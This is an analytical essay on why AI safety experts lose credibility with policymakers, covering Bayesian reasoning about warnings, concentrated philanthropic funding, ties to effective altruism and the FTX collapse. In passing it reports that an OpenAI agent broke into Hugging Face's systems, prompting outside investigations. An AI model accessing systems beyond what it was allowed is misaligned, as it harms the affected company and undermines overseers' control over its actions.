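# Why AI safety experts lose credibility with policymakers

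## What credibility with policymakers is and how it can be lost

AI safety experts are researchers, analysts and advocates whose main work is preventing severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence, such as AI-assisted biological and cyber attacks or people losing control of systems that outperform them. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) uses "AI safety" for the whole effort to prevent harm from AI systems, including company procedures and government standards. "Alignment" is the core technical problem of making sure that a highly capable system's objectives stay compatible with human values, even under attack or in unfamiliar conditions. Some of these experts work inside AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, others in universities, nonprofits or government. Few concentrate on policy. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a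 mid-2026 essay by the head of the French AI safety think tank CeSIA, cites an estimate of about 500 people in 45 organisations and puts the ratio in American AI governance at 3.6 researchers for every advocate.

The policymakers whom AI safety experts address are elected officials, government officials and staff members who shape law, regulation or international agreements. Few of them can check a technical claim about AI themselves. When YouGov polled British members of Parliament for Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023), only 23% felt they understood what AI would mean for citizens and society. In the US Congress, aides whose average age is 27 do much of the drafting, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026). Congress had its own technical advisers in the Office of Technology Assessment until it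 abolished the office in the 1990s. Lobbyists, companies and outside groups now provide that expertise, as Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* describes. (Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, also the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety work.) The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, cites a 2016 survey in which 81% of senior congressional staff called access to nonpartisan expertise very important, but only 24% were very satisfied with their access.

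Experts reach policymakers through several channels. They testify at hearings and respond to public consultations. Fellowship schemes place them temporarily in legislative offices and agencies. Think tanks publish briefs and meet officials in private. Government institutes that test AI models, Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also hire specialists from the field. Open letters work mostly through the press. In the summer of 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, signed by more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies, asked Washington to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI development. Companies use many of the same channels more heavily. According to a count by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, quoted by CeSIA's head, senior European Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI in 2023, of which 84 were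 with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics.

### Perceived knowledge and perceived honesty

An expert's credibility is a listener's belief that the expert knows the truth and will report it. Psychologists have used versions of this definition since the early 1950s. In 1951 Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave Yale students identical articles attributed to different sources. Some students read an article on the prospects for atomic submarines under the name of the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, while others read it under the name of the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. More students moved towards an article's position when they trusted its supposed source, but the difference had disappeared four weeks later.

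In *The Democratic Dilemma* (1998), the political scientists Arthur Lupia and Mathew McCubbins set out the conditions under which people learn from a speaker. A listener who cannot check a claim will accept it only if the speaker seems to know something the listener does not and seems to have a reason to tell the truth. Shared interests provide such a reason. Where they are missing, outside pressures can provide one: a real chance that someone will verify the statement, a penalty for lying, or visible effort or expense that nobody would take on for the sake of a falsehood. On this account, a speaker's party, employer or manner persuades listeners only as a clue to the speaker's knowledge or interests.

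Legislators seem to behave roughly this way among themselves. The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, reports research finding that when a legislator joins a new committee mid-term, the colleagues who usually cosponsor bills with that legislator begin to vote with them more often on the committee's subjects. Presumably those colleagues shared the legislator's interests all along, and the change came from the legislator now knowing more about those subjects than they did.

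Verification is a weak point for AI safety experts. Nobody can stage a civilisation-scale accident as a test, so the field has to reason about rare, extreme outcomes from sparse and indirect evidence, as Navaie argues. It has also done little of the checking that is possible. Navaie coded ten alignment papers and found that nine substantively discussed their own limitations, but none cited an independent replication, a third-party audit or an outside team's attempt to break its central claim. This was a pilot with a single coder, and its margin of error allows for such verification in up to 28% of papers, which would still be uncommon.

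Credibility is different from agreement. A minister may trust an expert's account of a risk but reject the proposed law as too costly, or back the law for electoral reasons while thinking the expert is a crank. Credibility is also different from power, since a government can believe a warning and still decline to act. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 American national security practitioners between 30 April and 15 July 2026, 87% of them current or former government employees. Of those who answered both questions, 61% put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they found acceptable. The median respondent saw a 33% chance of AI operating outside human control within ten years. Yet they split on policy, with 32% leaning towards safety, 29% towards speed of development and 38% choosing a balance. Jack Shanahan, a retired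 air force general, and Philip Reiner, who heads the institute behind the survey, write in the foreword that reaching the right verdict has been "insufficient to galvanize progress" in the institutions that need to act.

These figures probably overstate concern among officials at large. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recruited through professional networks, and 93% of their respondents had already engaged with AI policy. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, funded the work. The figures are still good evidence that experienced people can hold the belief while their institutions take no action.

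### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio measures how far an expert's warning should change a listener's mind. It is the probability that the expert warns if the danger is real, divided by the probability that the expert warns if it is not. By Bayes' rule, the listener multiplies the prior odds of danger by this ratio to get the new odds.

Suppose a policymaker initially thinks a danger is 5% likely, or odds of 1 to 19. If an expert warns 90% of the time when the danger is real and 10% of the time when it is not, a warning has a likelihood ratio of 9 and raises the odds to 9 to 19, or about 32%. If the policymaker instead thinks the expert would warn 60% of the time even when there is no danger, the ratio drops to 1.5, and the same warning raises the probability to only about 7%.

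| What the listener believes about the expert | Warns if danger is real | Warns if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Belief after the warning (from 5%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well informed and candid | 90% | 10% | 9 | 32% |
| As above, with one chance in ten of warning whatever the facts | 91% | 19% | 4.8 | 20% |
| Well informed, but inclined to warn anyway | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 7% |
| Candid, but poorly informed | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 7% |

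The last two rows show that doubts about an expert's knowledge and doubts about their honesty can do the same harm. In the second row, a policymaker who is 90% sure of an expert's good faith still ends up at 20% instead of 32%. Nearly all of that drop comes from the false-alarm figure, because a good expert's other figure is already close to its maximum.

Critics' charges against AI safety experts all bear on these two columns, since each raises a listener's estimate of how often the experts would warn without cause. If a few donors pay for most of the warnings, a listener may suspect that the experts would go on warning after the danger had passed, because their salaries depend on it. Many of the experts have ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that uses evidence and reasoning to do the most good and that backed AI safety early. A listener may think they believe in the danger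 because their friends do, and the fraud at FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was among the movement's largest donors, gave outsiders a reason to doubt its members' judgement. AI companies can benefit from a warning that advertises the power of their products or leads to rules that burden smaller rivals, whether or not the warning is true. And once politicians link a cause with the other party, they expect its advocates to demand regulation whatever the circumstances.

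Failed forecasts affect how knowledgeable policymakers think an expert is. If an expert raises an alarm and no event follows, policymakers have directly seen the expert warn when nothing was wrong. However, research on disaster warnings is divided over how much such false alarms reduce trust.

More experts do not automatically make up for the loss. Two independent warnings with a ratio of 9 each multiply to 81 and raise the policymaker's estimate from 5% to 81%. If the policymaker thinks both experts are repeating the view of a shared funder or movement, the second warning adds nothing and the estimate stays at 32%, the level after one warning. CeSIA's head, who argues for repeating the message to officials far more often, admits to often ignoring a problem until an independent source raises it too.

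The ratio in these calculations is the listener's estimate. It may be mistaken, and a false accusation lowers it as much as a true one. When a listener can follow and check an argument, its soundness doesn't depend on who makes it or who pays them. But most policymakers rely on testimony instead, and a witness's motives are fair evidence about how reliable that testimony is.

### Evidence on whom policymakers trust

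Few studies directly measure credibility with policymakers, and none of the surveys below isolates AI safety experts. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff come closest in *How New Issues Become Polarized*. In December 2021 they emailed 7,355 US state legislators, and 129 offices in 44 states took part, a response rate of about 2%. They asked legislators to rank seven groups by how important it was to listen to them on AI. Academic researchers and think tanks, ranked as a single group, came second on average among Democrats and third among Republicans. On narrower questions, both parties placed the group second on ethical and social issues and third on security and economic competitiveness. Republicans ranked private companies a standard deviation higher than Democrats did.

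Jacobson and colleagues also compared two Colorado bills. No academic testified on a 2021 bill about AI in insurance pricing, and it passed on a party-line vote. Six academics spoke or wrote in favour of a 2022 bill restricting facial recognition, which won more Republican support. The bills differed in subject and in which businesses objected, so the academics' involvement may explain little of the difference in support. The survey predates ChatGPT, and legislators who think academics are worth hearing may not find them believable on catastrophic risk. The safest reading is that academic experts started with a fair amount of goodwill in both parties.

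Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026) reports on a Penta Group survey of 2,060 US federal policymakers and senior staff, in which 27% said that AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17% in 2025. About the same share named experts, and about the same share named web searches. Only a modest share of respondents, then, say that experts of any kind inform their views.

In open-ended answers to the national security survey, respondents complained that government lacks the in-house skill to separate "promotional hype from technical reality", and many distrusted AI companies' marketing. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues did not ask whether that distrust extends to safety experts, some of whom work for those companies. Opinion may also have changed since the survey. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026)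 points out that the survey opened just after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability, and closed just before the news that an OpenAI agent had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

Other surveys that look relevant don't measure whom policymakers believe. The Future of Life Institute (2025) asked the American public whom they trust for guidance on AI safety. For *What Washington Says About AGI*, a blogger used language models to score every member of Congress on their public statements about human-level AI and existential risk. The blogger calls the method noisy, and politicians' statements are a poor guide to whom they believe.

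The evidence about AI safety experts in particular is mostly anecdotal, and much of it comes from the experts themselves. CeSIA's head recalls raising Claude Mythos in meetings with ministers' advisers and being asked, "isn't it just hype?" The advisers stayed suspicious of Anthropic. In every meeting since, CeSIA's head has had to concede that the company is good at marketing and that the model's capabilities are somewhat inflated, before insisting that the trend is real. If Lupia and McCubbins are right, such a concession should make the speaker seem more honest, but CeSIA's head reports that most policymakers still did not recognize the danger. The only account of these meetings comes from CeSIA's head, whose think tank does this kind of advocacy and who tells readers to discount the account accordingly.

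The same essay recounts how about ten civil society organisations drafted a joint submission to an international consultation. Most of them had publicly called for limits on dangerous AI, but their final text named no specific risk because they feared that officials would dismiss the whole submission if it mentioned a risk the officials did not believe in. The groups expected to lose credibility by being frank, but nobody found out whether they would have.

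CeSIA's head also says that at least a third of the policymakers they have met in international forums did not know that serious people think there is a big problem. Officials may therefore be unconcerned because they have never heard the experts' warnings, so their low concern is weak evidence that they have lost confidence in the experts.

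## Dependence on a few donors

Philanthropy provides most of the funding for AI safety experts outside the AI companies, and most of that comes from one grantmaker, Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Its money comes mainly from the Facebook fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) gives figures for thirteen funders, including Manifund itself, a small grantmaking platform. As of 1 November 2026, the figures for 2025 total about $566 million, of which Coefficient gave 72%. The expected total for 2026 is about $1.85 billion, of which Coefficient is expected to give 54%.

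| Funder | Given in 2025 | Share | Expected in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | 72% | $1,000M | 54% |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | 0% | $250M | 13% |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | 11% | $200M | 11% |
| Macroscopic | $30M | 5% | $100M | 5% |
| Astralis Foundation | not listed | – | $100M | 5% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | 6% | $64M | 3% |
| Seven others | $32M | 6% | $138M | 7% |

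These shares are rough. Coefficient's $1 billion for 2026 covers all catastrophic risks, including pandemics. If a quarter of it went to risks other than AI, Coefficient's share would be 47%. Some money is also counted twice, because Coefficient funds smaller grantmakers on the list. The table lists grantmakers rather than donors, so it makes funding look less concentrated than it is. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) used to spend only the money of Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype employee. In its main round for 2026, Tallinn paid for $34 million of grants and Moskovitz for $29 million. The table also leaves out what AI companies and governments spend on safety research.

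Funding has diversified somewhat, with Coefficient's share falling from 72% to 54%. The largest new donor is the OpenAI Foundation, whose wealth consists mostly of OpenAI shares. Without it, Coefficient's share for 2026 would be 62%. In June the foundation said it was finalising AI grants, but by November it had not published a list of them.

### Why thirty experts can count as two

The previous section gave the extreme case, in which a policymaker thinks two experts are repeating a shared funder's view and so learns nothing from the second. Usually the overlap is partial, and a formula from statistics shows how much it costs. Suppose n experts each estimate the size of a danger. Their errors are equally large on average, and the errors of any two experts have correlation r. The average of their estimates is then as accurate as the average of this many fully independent experts:

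effective voices = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Thirty experts whose errors correlate at 0.5 count as about two independent experts, and at 0.1 they count as about eight. The count can never exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation, so at 0.5 hiring another thirty experts raises it only from 1.94 to 1.97. Adding a single outsider whose errors are uncorrelated with theirs would raise it by one.

Here r is the correlation between experts' errors. Thirty astronomers may all predict the same eclipse because they are right, so agreement alone is no reason for suspicion. A common funder raises r if it picks people who already share its views, or if grantees avoid conclusions that might put a renewal at risk. There is no good estimate of r for AI safety experts. Their credibility depends on the policymaker's guess, and a policymaker who has just learned that one couple pays for most of the field will probably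 guess high.

Knowing who paid for a single piece of work can also lower trust in it. In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012), Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues sent abstracts of invented drug trials to 503 American internists, of whom 269 responded. The abstracts varied at random in how rigorous the trial was and in whether they listed the funder as a drug company, the National Institutes of Health, or nobody. When the abstract named a company, the doctors rated the same trial as less rigorous and had less confidence in the result. Their odds of being willing to prescribe the drug were about half those for a trial funded by the National Institutes of Health. The effect was about the same for rigorous trials as for sloppy ones.

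That last finding is bad news for experts who hope that careful work will be enough to earn trust. Doctors can judge a trial's methods, yet they still trusted well-designed trials less when a drug company funded them. Most policymakers can't judge AI research at all, so they have more reason to rely on who funded it. But Moskovitz and Tuna's philanthropy, unlike a drug company, has no product to sell. Policymakers who see it as similar to the National Institutes of Health may not discount the research it funds, while those who think its donors profit from AI companies may treat it like a drug company. These are extrapolations from how doctors responded to descriptions of hypothetical drugs.

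### From grants to advice in Washington

How much a funder shapes what experts say depends on what it funds. Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* traces how Coefficient became the field's main grantmaker after 2016, with $330 million in AI grants by 2023. It funded young researchers' training, conferences, academic work and new organisations, and in their account this let it express its "strategic preferences and ideology" through many channels. The field was open to this influence because funders get so little feedback on whether their grants are working. A malaria charity can count cases, but a funder trying to prevent an unprecedented catastrophe has to judge grants by its own theory of how the catastrophe might happen, which makes people with a different theory less likely to get money.

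Critics' main complaint about research priorities is that this theory draws attention away from harms that AI already causes. In Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023), Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, said she expected lawmakers to neglect bias, misinformation and privacy as a result. Coefficient accepts part of the broader criticism. In October 2025 it conceded that it held a "concentrated share" of the field's philanthropy and asked other donors to correct its blind spots, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* (Coefficient is Transformer's main funder).

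The Politico investigation dealt mostly with AI fellows whose salaries Coefficient was paying through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit it had effectively created in 2022. More than a dozen of these fellows worked in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The three senators leading on AI legislation under Majority Leader Chuck Schumer each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was drafting a plan to license AI developers, also had a Horizon fellow, who had come straight from OpenAI.

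The think tanks that advise Congress took larger sums. In the spring of 2023, the RAND Corporation received more than $15 million from Coefficient, which its chief executive, Jason Matheny, could spend at his discretion. That September, Matheny also became a trustee of the trust that helps govern Anthropic. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which Matheny had founded, received $97 million from Coefficient between 2019 and 2021, nearly its whole budget. A RAND scientist, Jeff Alstott, shared a plan for licensing advanced AI with about 40 congressional staff and asked other recipients to keep it off the public internet.

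Two ethics specialists objected. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight said fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought routing the money through Horizon looked like an attempt to hide its source.

Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the programme pursued no policy goals, did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risk and did not steer fellows to particular offices. Coefficient said it had played no active role in choosing, training or placing fellows. RAND said no funder could influence its analysis, and that Alstott's plan was an unfinished draft, not a RAND report. The offices of Blumenthal and of Martin Heinrich, one of the three senators working under Schumer, said the senators made their own decisions. The office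 of Todd Young, another of the three, said its fellow had little to do with AI policy. Other nonprofits also place fellows in Congress, and a 1970 law allows the practice.

These replies fit badly with a 2022 document in which Coefficient wrote that the fellowship would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks". In the same document, though, Coefficient wrote that it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. Politico established that one donor paid for much of the expertise available to Congress on AI and that officials could easily have missed this. It did not show that any fellow changed a bill on the funder's behalf, but the first finding alone may be enough to damage credibility. Three years later, conservative outlets were still pursuing the story. Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit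 shaped Biden-era AI policy* revisited the Georgetown centre's money and Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic.

Donors also decide which advocacy groups can keep operating. The Center for AI Policy lobbied Congress for a licensing regime and held more than 400 meetings with congressional staff in two years. It closed in 2025 because it ran out of money. SFF had funded it more than once, but no larger funder stepped in. Former staff have blamed funders for holding advocacy to too high a standard, and also admitted to hiring too fast and putting people in the wrong jobs. One of them estimated that direct advocacy makes up about 2.5% of AI safety spending, with a plausible range of 1% to 15%.

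It is hard to say how much of that low share reflects donors' preferences, because American donors get no tax deduction for gifts to groups that mainly lobby, and many foundations cannot fund such groups at all. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing her organisation money "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Nobody has produced evidence of such a motive, and Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation has funded at least one group that lobbies for AI rules.

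Taking Coefficient's money has not stopped grantees from criticising Anthropic either. In November 2026, just before Anthropic's stock market listing, *The MisAnthropic Statement* declared that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". Its signatories include Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of Resolution, to which Coefficient had announced a $160 million grant that July. The Center for AI Safety, which received $5.2 million from Coefficient in 2022, announced that it had signed too in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). So the field's errors about one company's conduct are probably less correlated than critics suppose. The statement gives a sceptic less evidence on the more basic question of whether advanced AI is dangerous, since the signatories from the field believe it is.

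### Donors and evaluators with an interest in Anthropic

Moskovitz took part in Anthropic's first fundraising round in 2021, which raised $124 million. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) names Tallinn as another early investor, so the main donors behind Coefficient and SFF both invested in a company whose regulation their grantees advise on. In 2023 Moskovitz told Politico that all returns from the stake would go "back into our philanthropic work" and that he had invested to make AI safer.

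That pledge removes the suspicion that Moskovitz funds warnings to get richer, but a milder one remains. If Anthropic's shares rise, he can fund more of the causes he cares about, and he may come to see the company's success as good for the world. Coefficient also has personal ties to Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and now works at the company.

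These interests are about to become much larger. Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. In March 2026 Transformer valued the pledges at $37.8 billion, using a Forbes estimate that each founder owned about 1.8% of a company then worth $380 billion. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that Anthropic listed in November at $1.5 trillion. At that valuation the pledges would be worth about $150 billion, if the founders still own the same percentages.

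Employees will add to this. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that Anthropic offered to match early staff's donations three to one, and that the company says about half its employees take part in donation matching. Anthropic has also promised 5% of its shares, which would be worth $75 billion at the listing price, to a public benefit fund if stockholders approve. Its *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) rules out using those shares for lobbying or political giving. Possible uses include gifts to traditional nonprofits and help for workers, while AI safety research stays inside the company.

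Alexander Berger, chief executive of Coefficient Giving, spoke of "$40-ish billion dollars a year" in new giving in an interview with Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. That figure covers all causes, though people have quoted it as a forecast of AI safety funding. The figure comes from a model by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who put the philanthropic assets created by Anthropic and OpenAI at $370 billion. Spending a tenth of that each year gives $37 billion. Berger told Smith that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", though Smith describes it as a favourite of Anthropic's executives.

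In September 2026, critics questioned whether the nonprofits that scrutinize AI companies are independent of them. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI asked two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* pointed out that Redwood's grant came from Coefficient and that Coefficient's next donors would hold shares in AI companies. It concluded that independent scrutiny of AI was becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". Two weeks later, Crozier (2026) put "independent" in quotation marks in the title *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*. The Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) called METR "Anthropic's favored 'third-party evaluator'" and likened the field to what it calls the censorship industry.

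The TNW argument deserves the most attention of these. One worry is that evaluators will go easy on companies whose shares fund them, and the other is that a crash in AI shares would shrink the budget for checking AI systems. Both are still mostly about the future, since the money that has sustained Redwood so far comes from Facebook shares. The charge against METR is weaker because the Foundation for Freedom Online leads with the political opinions of METR's chief executive and METR's work with RAND, rather than with money from Anthropic.

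### Totals that do not measure AI safety money

Some critics have inflated the sums. Bull Moose Project's *The $43 Billion Machine* says that a network of effective altruist donors and people connected to Anthropic has "deployed $5.9 billion" and pledged another $37.8 billion. The New York Post repeated the figures in an article about the spread of AI "doomerism", where readers could easily mistake the whole amount for spending on AI warnings.

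Coefficient's grants make up $3.9 billion of the $5.9 billion, and that figure combines AI with other causes. Most of Coefficient's money goes to causes other than AI. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, puts Coefficient's commitments to one set of global health charities at $4.5 billion for 2026 to 2028. Manifund's database of AI safety funding tracks $3.5 billion from more than 800 funders since 2007, which is less than the Bull Moose figure for Coefficient alone. The $37.8 billion matches Transformer's estimate of the Anthropic founders' pledges. None of the founders has promised that money to AI safety, and in the spring of 2026 the figure was still a valuation of private shares.

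The critics have backers too. The blog post *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* notes that the Bull Moose Project has financial ties to the Conservative Partnership Institute, a group overseen by a former chief of staff to President Trump. It also notes that the Post quoted the head of Build American AI without saying who funds the group. Build American AI's parent is a political fund whose contributors include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman. These ties don't make AI safety funding any less concentrated. The critic who cited $43 billion would have had a better case using the 72% figure.

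### The defence and the safeguards

Defenders of the donors say, with good reason, that the donors funded work nobody else would. Campos and Schiff describe a community that took up extreme AI risk before most universities and other institutions did, and that had to fund people without degrees or track records in the subject because none existed. Berger told Smith that ten years ago the topic struck people as "really weird", and that organisations like Redwood "clearly would not exist" without philanthropy. Governments have since set up institutes to test AI models, but Berger says they struggle to keep their staff. Horizon's director has similarly argued that Congress would not need his fellows if it had enough permanent experts of its own.

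The shortage of other donors explains how experts became dependent through no fault of their own, but it does not help a policymaker judge how far to trust them. A witness employed by the plaintiff has a conflict of interest even if no one else could have employed them. The explanation also becomes weaker each year, as more donors become available and experts can turn some money down.

Some organisations already limit whose money they accept. METR told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives or "people we work directly with on major risk management decisions", and that it usually applies tighter limits than these. Astralis, which pools gifts from more than a dozen donors, goes further in its written policy by also refusing money from employees of the major AI companies. It says that no single donor dominates. By contrast, Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress,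 accepts money from the large AI companies. As of March 2026, the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had published no policy on gifts from those companies' staff.

Coefficient has begun to invest in for-profit AI safety and biosecurity companies, which would normally leave it owning shares in businesses that its policy grantees might help or hurt. In October 2026 it adopted a rule that, by default, it will immediately give those shares to a malaria charity. Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) gives the purpose as keeping Coefficient's AI policy work "credibly independent". The shares may be worth hundreds of millions of dollars, so giving them away is a costly signal that ought to persuade people who cannot verify a donor's motives.

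The rule still leaves gaps. It applies only to equity that Coefficient receives from now on, so it doesn't cover the stake in Anthropic that Moskovitz bought in 2021. Coefficient is also a major supporter of the malaria charity, so a rise in the shares' value could reduce the grants Coefficient needs to make. That interest is remote, and few officials would care about it.

Money that passes through an intermediary is a bigger problem. An Anthropic employee can give to Coefficient or Longview, which can then fund an evaluator that would refuse the same gift if it came directly. Anthropic's safety policy requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. Yet Karnofsky, who led the work on that policy, has written that Anthropic employees "could be a major source of donations" for the nonprofits most likely to do the reviewing. Only a rule that traces money back to the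 original donor would cover these gifts, and any evaluator that relies on a large pooled fund would find that rule awkward to follow.

The field also struggles to fix both of its funding problems at once. To depend less on Coefficient, it needs more large donors, but most of the new fortunes held by people who care about AI safety are in Anthropic and OpenAI shares. An organisation that turns those donors away to stay independent will often still rely on Moskovitz and Tuna.

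## Ties to effective altruism and the collapse of FTX

Moskovitz and Tuna are also the main donors to effective altruism (EA), so their money links AI safety to a movement with many other concerns. EA dates from 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to the charities they judge most effective. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that many of the movement's members later went to work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, often on safety. The movement's careers service, 80,000 Hours, had encouraged them to.

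The overlap extended to Washington's think tanks. In December 2023 a VentureBeat reporter interviewed two RAND researchers and Anthropic's head of security about protecting AI models from theft, and found that all three had close ties to EA. AI safety experts also adopted some of EA's vocabulary, such as "x-risk" for dangers that could end humanity and "expected value" for the value of an outcome multiplied by its probability.

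Concern about AI is older than EA, though. In 1960, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned about machines pursuing purposes their makers had specified badly. Mark Beall, a former head of AI policy at the US Defense Department, told VentureBeat in January 2024 that officials were working on AI "long before self-promoted 'effective altruists' stumbled into Washington policymaking circles". At the time, he ran a company that sold AI testing to government, so he had a commercial interest in the subject, but he had taken no philanthropic money, the kind of funding that critics of EA complain about.

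### How EA's other beliefs affect a warning

Many EA members are longtermists, who hold that effects on the far future should dominate today's decisions. If 100 trillion people could live in the future, cutting the risk of extinction by one in ten thousand would save 10 billion lives in expectation, more than are alive today. Müller and Spielkamp, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, object that this arithmetic lets a speculative danger override any present concern, including human rights. They add that the probabilities are falsely precise because they come from polling experts about something unprecedented. Their organisation, AlgorithmWatch, campaigns against the harms automated systems do now, and says it also takes long-term risks seriously.

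Longtermism also makes a warning less informative. A policymaker deciding what to do about AI needs to know whether the chance of catastrophe is nearer 20% or 0.1%, but someone who accepts the arithmetic above would campaign in either case. The campaign is therefore almost no evidence of which is right. An expert can avoid this by giving a probability and basing the argument only on people alive today. A 10% chance of killing everyone is 800 million expected deaths even without counting future generations, and many EA members do think the chance is substantial.

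Some of the movement's other causes sound odder. EA donors pay for equipment that stuns farmed shrimp before slaughter. They reason that farms kill hundreds of billions of shrimp a year, so even a modest chance that shrimp suffer matters. A listener who finds this ridiculous may trust the same people less on AI. Talking Points Memo's *We Need to Talk about AI, the ‘Rationalists’ and ‘Longtermism’* shows this reaction in a liberal political writer with no technical background. The writer calls the popular versions of these ideas absurd and says that their prevalence among people who fear AI "gives me a lot of pause", but also insists that none of this shows AI is safe.

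The public seems less put off by effective altruism (EA). Jamie E and Moss (2025), in *Wave 2 of Pulse*, gave Americans who had not heard of EA a short description that mentioned factory farming and risks from AI. They estimate that 57% would respond positively and 7% negatively. The description left out shrimp welfare and the calculations about future generations, which critics usually quote.

### Bankman-Fried's money

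Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, was effective altruism's most famous donor. In 2022 his foundation started the Future Fund, which made grants to reduce long-term risks such as pandemics and AI. FTX went bankrupt that November. His trading firm, Alameda Research, had been secretly borrowing billions from FTX's pool of money, and FTX's advertised $250 million insurance fund was made up, as Time recounts. A jury convicted him of fraud in 2023, and he is serving a 25-year sentence.

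Before it collapsed, FTX had given roughly $190 million to philanthropic causes, including some for AI safety. Its bankruptcy estate asked for the money back and recovered about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without going to court. Effective Ventures, the umbrella charity for several effective altruism organisations, paid the estate $26,786,503, equal to all that it had received from FTX in 2022.

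Bankman-Fried also spent heavily on politics. His brother Gabe ran a lobbying group, Guarding Against Pandemics, which endorsed candidates from both parties. According to NBC News' *Brothers behind Democrats' 'crypto PAC' say they're actually pandemic-focused*, a linked fund, Protect Our Future, then campaigned for some of the endorsed Democrats and none of the Republicans. Sam gave that fund $27 million. In May 2022 he became the Democratic National Committee's biggest single donor, according to The Intercept (2022), while another FTX executive, Ryan Salame, cultivated Republicans. Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda and later pleaded guilty to fraud, said Bankman-Fried expected "very high returns in terms of influence" from fairly small sums.

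The spending achieved little on pandemic policy. Schleifer reported in the newsletter Puck that the brothers wanted Congress to spend $30 billion on preventing pandemics, but the 2021 reconciliation bill contained nothing close to that and then failed altogether. Protect Our Future spent the most on Carrick Flynn, an Oregon congressional candidate who had worked on AI governance, but he lost in the primary. Gabe Bankman-Fried left the lobbying group when FTX collapsed.

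FTX also invested about $500 million in Anthropic. Strom (2026) emphasizes this investment in *Sam Bankman-Fried Is the Spiritual (and Financial) Godfather of Anthropic AI*, and "financial godfather" is a fair description for 2022, when Bankman-Fried led a $580 million round more than four times the size of Anthropic's first. But FTX's bankruptcy estate sold the shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion to repay creditors, so FTX had no stake in Anthropic when the company listed in November 2026.

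### Tainted money, poor judgement or an excuse to deceive

The 2022 grants did come from tainted money, as critics charge. That has little bearing on whether the recipients' warnings are accurate, unless they knew where the money came from, and there is no public evidence that grantees working on AI knew. Bankman-Fried also funded pandemic prevention, and his fraud did not make pandemics any less dangerous. Repaying the grants resolved much of the ethical problem, though some grantees had already spent the money.

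A policymaker has better grounds for doubting the community's judgement. The Future Fund's staff were supposed to anticipate disasters, but they did not foresee the collapse of their own donor. *How has FTX’s collapse impacted EA?* (2023), an analysis on the movement's own forum, mentions allegations that EA leaders had received warnings about Bankman-Fried's behaviour. In their defence, professional investors with better access to FTX's accounts also missed the fraud, and detecting fraud is a different skill from assessing a technology. More worryingly, members may have trusted Bankman-Fried because people they admired trusted him. If they formed their views on AI in the same way, many opinions that seem independent really come from a few people. One EA member, commenting on a survey of the damage, recalled people being "incredibly deferential" to leaders before the collapse.

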